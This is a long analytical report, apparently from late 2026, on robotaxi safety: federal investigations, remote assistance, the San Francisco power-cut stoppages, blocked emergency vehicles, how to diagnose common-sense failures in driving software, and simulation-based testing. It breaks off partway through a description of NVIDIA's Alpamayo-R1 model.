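On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition concerns roughly 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. Three of the reports are social media posts that came with the petition. NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition, and it has not found a defect.

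| Federal case | System | Alleged problem | Reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE25012, opened October 2025 | Supervised | Red lights, opposing lanes, wrong lanes, rail crossings | 80 by December 2025, possibly with overlaps | No outcome announced |
| Visibility case, upgraded March 2026 | Supervised | No timely warning when cameras see poorly | Nine incidents, one fatal; six more crashes under review | No outcome announced |
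| DP26010, opened October 2026 | Robotaxi | Speeding in active school zones | Four, no crashes | Decision on the petition pending |

Dividing these counts by the number of cars would not show that the robotaxis are worse, because robotaxis drive many more miles per car and a petitioner picked the videos. But the allegation is easier to judge than most of those about supervised cars. If a robotaxi is driving itself at 25 mph through an active 15 mph zone, it doesn't matter whether a driver had time to intervene. The speed matters even if no child is in sight, because the car needs more than twice the distance to stop at 25 mph as at 15 mph.

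## Stopped cars and remote help

A level 4 car has no driver to fall back on when its software has low confidence in what to do. It can slow down, stop, or request help from a remote worker, and it often does all three in turn. This caution prevents collisions, but it can also leave the car blocking traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, it left Waymos stopped at dark intersections and in front of emergency vehicles.

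### How a car asks for help

In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The robotaxi companies describe much the same process:

1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure. The car usually slows or stops, and sends a request. Waymo's cars may do this even when they could confidently drive on.
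2. The request goes to a free worker. At Waymo, the worker must hold a certificate for that kind of question. Waymo's workers don't watch a car until it sends a request.
3. The worker looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path. A Motional worker might suggest two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.
4. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. One Waymo held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
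5. The car drives on, and the worker takes the next request.

At Waymo, the answer takes a matter of seconds on average, and the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone replies.

The check in step 4 is good at catching advice that would lead to a collision. It is much weaker when the car requests information it cannot determine itself, as in Austin, where a worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus's signals were off. Remote help also depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. The Waymos that failed to recognize ramp-closure signs in Phoenix probably detected no uncertainty that would have triggered a request for help.

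A request for help that ends well doesn't appear in the crash data, just as a violation without a collision doesn't. If a worker correctly tells a Waymo that a bus is still signalling, the car waits and then drives on, and California doesn't count the stop as an immobilization either. Remote workers probably contribute little to Waymo's low injury rate, because collisions happen too fast for them to prevent. But they do resolve the scenes an outsider would most want to know about, which are the ones the software could not interpret alone.

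### Advice and remote driving

According to the California State Assembly, the state's rules distinguish between remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software. Delays in sending pictures and commands matter more for remote driving. At 25 mph, a car moves almost 3 metres in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver would be steering by an outdated picture. The same delay makes little difference when a worker is advising a stationary car.

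The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | No |
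| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained worker in the United States can use it to move the car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo does not call it that. Moving 15 metres would take about 17 seconds, which is a long time in a freeway lane but much better than waiting for a tow truck. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

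The extra tenth of a second of delay with Waymo's overseas staff hardly matters when a car has stopped to request help, though it is part of why Markey's office considers those staff a serious risk. The office's objection that they hold Philippine driving licences is more reasonable, since traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules, and California accepts foreign licences. A worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer in Austin, so employing only American staff would not have prevented it.

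### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. The best available clue is Waymo's statement that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars at the time, or at least 43 for each worker on duty.

Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker was on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds, workers who never paused could answer one request for every 3 miles driven. The real rate must be lower, because staff need slack and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The staffing numbers are consistent with one answer every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

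Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. This suggests its software has become better at getting around obstacles, but these figures are shares of all remote interactions, so the total amount of help could have gone up or down.

Waymo calls its remote help figures trade secrets. May Mobility adds that companies measure remote help differently, so publishing the figures could mislead people. The disengagement reports showed that this is a good reason not to rank companies, but one company's rate over several years would still be informative. The most useful figure would be the share of requests in which a human's answer changed what the car did, which Markey asked for but no company supplied.

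### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law expects of human drivers. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and waited for the answer.

This timeline combines Waymo (2026), the company's reply to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

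| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals were already dark, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation that had caused the outage and had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began sending cars back to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down. |
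| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out for a call near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocked one of their units. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

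Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not continue without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car then drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car fewer than 64 times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. It also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day (Waymo, 2025). Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

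Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential, so there is still no public information on how long the cars blocked particular streets. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, which adds up to at least 53 hours. The longest delay the city documented for a transit vehicle was 41 minutes.

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That is about 3% of the 1,593 stops, although many of those stops may have bothered nobody. Estimates based on calls from the public will therefore miss most long stops.

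Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

### Why the rule failed for a whole fleet

For a single car, waiting for confirmation makes sense because it takes a few seconds, while crossing at the wrong moment could cause a serious crash. But the wait is short only if few other cars are requesting confirmation, and a power cut makes hundreds of cars request it at once.

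A small increase in demand can cause long delays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 70, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker. This could explain why the cars coped for hours and then suddenly got stuck. The requests surged at about sunset, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret, though Waymo does not give that as a reason.

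Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS points out, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He is right that Waymo could have pulled its cars off the streets earlier. But the cars' software also contributed, because it kept them waiting at the intersection however long the queue for remote help became. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no remote worker answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote workers are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Either measure could have limited the trouble, although a car stuck in traffic may have nowhere to pull over.

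Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so staff can act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they do little for other events that affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

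The city is more worried about an earthquake, which could start fires and destroy roads that emergency vehicles need. It could also cut the phone network, leaving the cars unable to reach remote staff. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address, but this is hard to accept because an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

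### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

San Francisco has complained about robotaxis since the first large fleets. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority told the commission that people had called 911 about driverless cars stopped in traffic, some for minutes and some for hours. That August, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise then agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

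Waymo's hotline had already failed before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

By July 2026, the fire department had 31 internal reports about driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The number matches the 31 hotline calls only by coincidence. The department did not say what period the reports cover. San Francisco's filing on the power cut was also made on behalf of the police, but it contains no separate police count.

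These records cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse per mile, because the fleets have grown, Cruise no longer operates, and crews busy with an emergency may not report every incident. Waymo knew of two cases during the power cut in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The mayor said in July 2026 he had seen improvements over the last couple of years. In the same week, NHTSA (2026) told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of interference over recent months, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and fire. NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

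When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may let them drive it away. Each step occupies someone who should be dealing with the emergency.

Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute call, but a quick answer does not by itself clear a stopped car. A San Francisco supervisor is also preparing a fee for companies whose cars get in the way, and a member of Congress has proposed federal standards against blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

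### The stoppage in Wuhan

The trouble in San Francisco started outside the company, but the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, seems to have started inside it. The cars began to stop in the middle of roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. According to Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said 100 or more cars had stopped.

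Some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). GDN Online reports that the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes videos in which other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

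If safety stops were the cause, each car did what its designers intended after a fault. Stopping at once may be right for a car that can no longer steer reliably, but a car that has only lost contact with its operator would be safer driving on to the next exit. Baidu's cars may have been unable to do that, but the cause was still under investigation when these reports appeared.

### When stopping is safe

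Whether a stop is safe depends mostly on where the car stops and what is coming towards it. On a quiet 25 mph street with confusing lane markings, stopping is usually a good choice, and the main drawback is a short delay. A driver behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 27 metres to stop.

On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 114 metres to stop and doesn't expect to find a stationary car in the lane. A self-driving car that becomes unsure there should normally slow down gradually and leave the road. On rail tracks, stopping is worse than almost any alternative, because a train cannot swerve and may need more than a kilometre to stop. The car must check that there is room on the far side before it starts to cross. If it becomes unsure halfway, it should clear the tracks before asking for help.

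A fire scene is harder because the right response depends on what the crew needs. San Francisco firefighters report meeting Waymos nose to nose. The car detects the siren and stops, which is often what a driver should do, but here it blocks the fire engine. A human driver would see that the engine needs the space and reverse or pull into a driveway. Remote help can come too late, even if a worker answers within seconds, because the car first has to detect that stopping has not solved the problem.

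## How to decide whether an error is a failure of common sense

When a Waymo stops in front of an oncoming fire engine, its software may not connect the siren with the engine's need for space, or it may make that connection but give more weight to staying still. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart, but they need different fixes, and a lack of common sense would explain only the first.

### Six possible verdicts

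An investigator should first check whether the driving system was working. Pony.ai's test car hit a road divider after its software had shut down, so that crash counts as a breakdown, like a burst tyre, and needs no further sorting. If the system was working, the investigator can go down this table and stop at the first description that fits.

| Verdict | What went wrong first | Evidence needed |
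|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | No sensor picked up the object or signal in time | Raw sensor recordings, with distances and times |
| Not recognized | The sensors picked it up, but the software misclassified or ignored it | The object list, with the class and confidence at each moment |
| Wrongly predicted | The software recognized it but forecast the wrong movement | The stored forecasts, compared with what happened |
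| Goals wrongly ranked | The forecast was sound, but the planner preferred a worse path | The score of every candidate path, including the right one |
| Knowledge missing | Every recorded step worked, but nothing in the system represented the fact that mattered | Repeated trials in which testers change that fact |
| Wrong human advice | The car waited and requested help, and a person answered wrongly | The question, the pictures the worker had, the answer and the delay |

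Uncertainty is not a failure if the car handles it properly. A Waymo in Austin stopped when it could not determine whether a bus's signals were on. It sent a question to a remote worker, and the first failure was the worker's wrong answer.

Missing knowledge is the hardest explanation to prove. In the example of the ball in the street, every recorded step works, but the car still goes too fast because nothing in it links balls to children. Even if every recorded step worked, that isn't enough to prove missing knowledge, because the logs may leave out the step that failed.

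Missing knowledge can also cause an earlier step to fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. More training images would probably fix that without any everyday reasoning. Waymo's wrong prediction of a towed pickup's path is a better candidate for a failure of common sense, because anyone who understands towing can work out where the pickup will go.

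Even complete logs may not show whether the planner received information about an object. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that passes on both a readable list of objects and learned numerical codes, which people cannot easily interpret. If a school bus's stop arm is missing from the list, the codes may still have carried some information about it to the planner. Engineers can check by rerunning the scene with a clearer stop arm. If the car then stops, "not recognized" is probably the right verdict.

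### The known errors, sorted

| Error | Verdict | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Not recognized | Little; the forecasts also failed for reasons of their own |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | None of the six: the system had shut down | Little |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Not sensed or not recognized | Whether any sensor picked up the woman under the car |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Wrongly predicted | Whether the software had any model of towing |
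| Waymo, utility pole, gates and chains | Open | Whether the software detected them |
| School buses, cars that yielded and then drove on, 2025 | Wrongly predicted, then goals wrongly ranked | Whether the logs support Waymo's account |
| School buses, cars that never slowed, 2025 | Open | Whether the software recognized the bus and its signals |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | None of the six: advice came too late | How many stops had other causes |
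| Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong human advice | Why the worker answered "No" |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Open | Whether the car should have slowed before the girl was visible |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Open | What the suspected system failure was |
| Ramp-closure signs, Phoenix, 2026 | Not recognized | Whether the sensors picked up the signs in time |
| Floodwater, 2026 | Goals wrongly ranked or knowledge missing | How the planner weighed the risk of deep water |
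| Cones, Bay Area, May 2026 | Not recognized, goals wrongly ranked, or both | Which applied to each of the seven cars |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Open | The cause |
| Officer's hand signal, 2026 | Probably knowledge missing | Whether the software kept the order in memory |
| Traffic break, 2026 | Open | Whether the software recognized the patrol cars' purpose |
| German test van, bus ahead, 2026 | Not recognized: the software lost track of the bus | Little |
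| Tesla, red lights, wrong lanes and rail crossings | Open | Nearly everything before the violation |

Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation only in the case of the officer's hand signal, and the evidence for that is a short press account. The other cases don't show that missing knowledge is rare, since proving it takes experiments and companies publish brief descriptions of their errors.

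A second safeguard must have failed when Waymos entered closed lanes in October and November. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an independent layer of software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer let these paths through, perhaps because it had the same mistaken information about the lanes.

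### The argument for missing common sense

Raichelgauz argues in *Autonomous cars need common sense* that driverless cars outperform people in many situations but "fail in ways that no human would" because they lack common sense. Raichelgauz is from Autobrains, which sells driving AI, and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The argument is still worth considering, and it depends on four premises.

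One premise is that **a person would not make the error**. Taken literally, this is false for school buses, because five human drivers in Austin passed the same bus that a Waymo passed on 12 January. The premise is true of attentive licensed drivers, but only because an "elementary error" is defined as one they would not make. Attention may then explain the difference between these drivers and the car as well as knowledge does.

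*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives a better example of a common-sense failure. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT, was taking a delivery on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. A FedEx truck stood facing uphill with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to get past, while Brooks walked toward it to keep it back. Brooks writes that "any human driver would have figured out what was going on" and turned round, realizing that the truck would leave uphill. The Waymo eventually turned, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had directed it. This is one witness's account without logs, but inattention is an unlikely explanation because the car had time to observe the scene between attempts.

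**People avoid the error through general knowledge.** The FedEx truck fits this criterion well, since a driver has to combine the slope, the load and what delivery drivers usually do. School buses are a less clear case because people learn to stop for them as a specific traffic rule, which a car can obey without any wider understanding.

People can also avoid a mistake before they have the relevant knowledge. Koopman once slowed down for a dog standing in the road and a person at the roadside because something about the scene felt risky. He realized only after a closer look that the dog was straining against a leash he couldn't see. A machine could slow down too, without inferring the leash, if it could estimate its own uncertainty well. But Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar cases like this one.

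**The driving system lacks that knowledge.** Waymo's recall report on school buses is evidence against this for some of the errors, because those cars had already begun to yield. The system could produce the right response but followed another goal instead.

Waymo's cars also have access to some general knowledge, because the company trains one part of its driving model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it is clear. The car could physically pass, but this component can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, shows a model of this general kind answering whether a driver may park in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday.

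But knowledge somewhere in the system may not affect the steering in time. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own, so it uses them to give hints to faster software. It gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of a scene where these models are crucial. Three months later, it filed a recall because its cars might not stay stopped for an officer's signal. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether the models contributed to the error. The premise would be easier to defend if it claimed only that the system doesn't reliably use the knowledge when choosing a path.

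**More miles will not give the cars common sense.** The closed-lane errors came back after the June remedy. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, had already counted construction zones as the third problem that a quick fix by Waymo failed to solve. New cities also expose the cars to new situations, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that they keep meeting ones for which they have no scripted response.

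This premise is probably right about miles alone, for the reasons given in the long-tail model. But Waymo also uses simulation, and much of what Gemini learned came from material unrelated to driving. So the conclusion that the gap will last also depends on no other kind of training being able to close it, and nobody has shown that.

### Critics, defenders and their forecasts

Koopman comes closest to making the whole argument. He writes that "machine learning has no common sense" and that it imitates common sense unevenly. He doubts that training will solve the long tail of rare cases in the foreseeable future, and thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he wants people to supply common sense through remote assistance. For that to work, the car must detect that it needs help, and the remote worker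 must understand the scene, have the time and means to resolve the problem, and answer correctly.

Koopman traces practically every incident in the news to a failure of one of these conditions. This method is useful for checking a remote service but too coarse for diagnosis. For example, a car that passes a bus because its goals are in the wrong order has also failed to ask for help, but improving when it asks would not correct the order of its goals.

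Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote about commonsense reasoning with Ernest Davis, argued in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (August 2023) that unusual situations often confound machine learning. He wanted researchers to develop new methods for handling them and expected similar trouble in automated medicine if they did not. Waymo has since moved further towards large learned models, which learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors". Its low injury rate suggests that this approach can go further than the essay implied. Yet Waymo has also kept a readable object list and a separate safety check, so it doesn't rely on learning from data for everything.

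Waymo's remote workers do not watch a car until it sends a request. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, overstates their supervision when she says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that "there is no such thing as truly self-driving cars" because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them.

Cummings worries mainly that neural networks are unpredictable, and she points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In a chatbot, much of that variation comes from deliberate random sampling, which engineers can switch off. A more serious problem for a car is that a small change in the scene may change its response. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) sorts California crashes under perception, planning, struck from behind, and unexpected actions by others. She has no category for common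 sense, and the remedy she proposes is better systems engineering.

Brooks emphasizes the humans who keep the service going, and he expects how often they intervene to determine whether robotaxis make money. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, takes a middle position in an interview quoted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. He thinks the technology has crossed a threshold, but says of the human driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

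Waymo's researchers expect scale and engineering together to close the gap. The company reports that larger models follow the same scaling laws as language models, so their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. Each week, an AI critic searches millions of miles of driving for poor behaviour. Engineers retrain the models on what it finds and test the result in simulation. Waymo argues that this cycle can systematically address the long tail of rare situations.

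Waymo does not expect better models to be enough. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He says pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are more optimistic about such systems and claim that theirs can reason like humans. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favor Waymo because of its long head start.

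Motional agrees with Koopman that cars need commonsense reasoning, but it wants to teach that reasoning directly and expects cars to learn it from the right data. With a laboratory at UCLA, it has built a dataset of more than 20,000 rare events, totaling over 105 hours.

The forecasts on both sides have a mixed record:

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Failed. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this eight years early, but objects that it has humans in the loop |
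| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis with designated pick-up and drop-off points will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Holding. Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in late October |
| Brooks, January 2026: Tesla is years away from realistic deployment of a robotaxi without a steering wheel | Failed, unless a small service doesn't count. The Cybercab has run in Austin since September |
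| Industry executives, 2017: 18 forecasts due by the end of 2025 | Failed. Brooks found that none had come true |
| Koopman: end-to-end learning will do well in normal driving but be hard to correct in unusual cases | Undecided. Errors recurred, but Waymo says its system is not purely end-to-end |

### Three objections

People make elementary errors that robotaxis don't, such as driving drunk and looking at their phones. Even Zipper (2026), who concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether they are, accepts that driverless cars will not drive drunk. So a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus cannot show that robotaxis are worse drivers overall. Koopman replies that no human driver could contest a school bus ticket by pointing to a good record. That is a fair point about legal responsibility, but a city choosing between two kinds of driver should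 count both kinds of error. Human errors have less force as an objection to the diagnosis that the robotaxi lacked common sense. A drunk driver who passes a school bus still knows what a stop arm means, and that driver's mistake is no evidence that the robotaxi's software had the same knowledge.

The second objection is that preventing injuries matters more than understanding. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compares them to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early. More than 39,000 Americans died on the roads in the year the neurosurgeon cites. If a fleet prevents most serious injuries, it seems perverse to keep it off the road because it reasons differently from people.

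Koopman answers that the overall effect at scale will take years to establish, and that in the meantime society will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident. He admits that this isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, so his answer is more a prediction about public opinion than a reason to ignore the injury rate. A better reply is that driving software, unlike a drug after its trial, changes with each release and moves onto new roads. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes was hard to predict from its record on surface streets. If a system understood what cones mean, we would have some reason to expect good behaviour before it had a record. Still, the injury rate is a strong reason to keep the cars on the kinds of street where they achieved it.

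Finally, "common sense" may be only a name for the list of failures. If someone says a car drove between cones because it lacks common sense, and then cites the same incident as proof that it does, the explanation is circular. Koopman's definition of an edge case has a similar problem. He uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that every mistake not caused by an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, so no mistake could count as evidence against his view.

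The idea of a common-sense failure becomes useful if it predicts errors that nobody has listed yet. The German van's software lost track of a bus directly ahead, a Waymo drove on when something blocked its view of an officer, and Cruise's car moved off with a woman underneath it. In each case, the vehicle drove as though something it could no longer detect had ceased to matter. That pattern could be used to predict trouble with a road worker hidden behind a truck. But the three systems come from different developers, and many tracking programs keep hidden objects in memory for a short time, so the pattern is worth testing but proves little yet.

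### Changing one feature at a time

Koopman's essay contains a good test case, although he uses it to make a different point. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Testers can keep the person, clothing, street and lighting the same and change only whether the pole is fixed.

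Testers should score the scenes in pairs, counting a pair as right only if the car handles both scenes correctly. A planner that does the same thing every time will get half the scenes right but none of the pairs. One that chooses at random will get about a quarter of the pairs right. If a car fails the pairs, the testers must also check whether its software detected the difference between the poles, because the fault may be in recognition.

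Separating missing knowledge from wrong priorities requires a second change. The testers leave the important object as it is and remove whatever makes the wrong action attractive:

| Scene | What the testers remove | Result if goals are wrongly ranked | Result if knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Any sign that the car is in the bus's way | The car waits | The car still drives on |
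| Lane closed by cones | The merging traffic beside the car | The car stays in the open lane | The car still enters the closed lane |
| Flooded road | The traffic close behind | The car stops | The car still drives in |
| Officer hidden by a truck | The vehicles waiting behind | The car waits | The car still enters the intersection |

These results are informative only if the logs show that the software recognized the bus, cones, water or officer. The car also has an incentive to finish its trip in every scene, which a developer can weaken by providing another equally quick route. Testers should repeat each scene with different vehicles, places and lighting, since a car may have learned the right response to one particular arrangement.

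Waymo's simulator is suited to these comparisons. It can start from a real scene and change the weather, the time of day, the other road users or the traffic lights, and the simulated traffic reacts to what the car does. Waymo could run the comparisons for each of its recalls and publish the results without revealing its code.

Developers are also trying to make learned systems produce explanations of their own behavior. Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional, describes work with MIT to explain why such a system might brake on a clear road. An explanation can suggest which feature to change, but testers still have to change it and see whether the car behaves differently.

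## How to test driving models on rare scenes

Testers need scenes they can control so that they can change one feature and check how the car responds. They can replay recorded drives, run a simulator, use a closed track, or stage encounters with real vehicles and people. Replay and simulation cover many scenes cheaply but get some of the world's reactions to the car wrong. Tests with real vehicles avoid most of these errors but cover few scenes.

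### Replay, simulation and the test track

In log replay, engineers run new software on sensor recordings from past drives. A company can rerun every school bus encounter it has recorded, using real sensor data. But the recording stays the same whatever the software decides. If the car changes lanes where it didn't in the original drive, a vehicle in the next lane still follows its recorded path, as the chipmaker NVIDIA explains.

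A recording can also show the software how the original driver responded. If the driver was already braking for a bus, the software receives a history of falling speed and may simply continue it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), a Waymo team, note in *WOD-E2E* that some studies got strong results on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, by extrapolating the car's past motion without any camera images.

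In a simulator, the software's choices affect what happens next. NVIDIA's AlpaSim rebuilds recorded drives as 3D scenes and, as the car moves, renders what its cameras would capture from each new position. The results can differ greatly from those from replay. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compares two ways of generating a car's path. Their errors differed by only 5 percent in replay, but in simulation the better one drove more than twice as far between at-fault incidents (1.27 km against 0.59 km).

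The rendered pictures become less reliable as the car moves away from its recorded path. NVIDIA therefore excluded incidents that happened more than 4 metres from that path. An American freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so this rule could exclude an incident in which the car drives between cones and keeps going.

Simulated traffic is another weak point. In the 2025 tests, other road users followed their recorded paths, much as in replay. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the car. This is an improvement, but a model trained on ordinary traffic may rarely produce the odd behaviour that testers most need. Scenes from OmniDreams, NVIDIA's rare-scene generator (NVIDIA, 2026), need the same scrutiny.

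Closed-course tests use the car's real sensors, brakes and tyres. Testers can put a dummy child behind a parked van without endangering anyone, but an empty track lacks the clutter of a real street. A staged encounter adds real equipment or people, as when Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses in an Austin parking lot. At five minutes a run, the 2,995 clean bus encounters calculated earlier would take about 250 hours. That is feasible, but the runs would be so similar that they would count for much less than encounters in traffic.

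Real trials may be most useful for checking the simulator. A developer could stage 50 encounters, simulate the same 50, and compare where the car stops. If the results match in dry weather but not in rain, the developer should not rely on the simulator for rain.

### From camera frames to a path

A vision-language-action (VLA) model adds driving to a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. Developers hope this training will supply general knowledge, since the text and images may cover tow trucks, floods and hand signals that rarely appear in driving logs. If this works, it would partly address the complaint that driving systems lack common sense.

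Alpamayo-R1, whose design NVIDIA has published in detail, works like this:

1. Two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply recent frames. An encoder turns each frame into tokens, the numerical units in which the model processes both pictures and text. A frame of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
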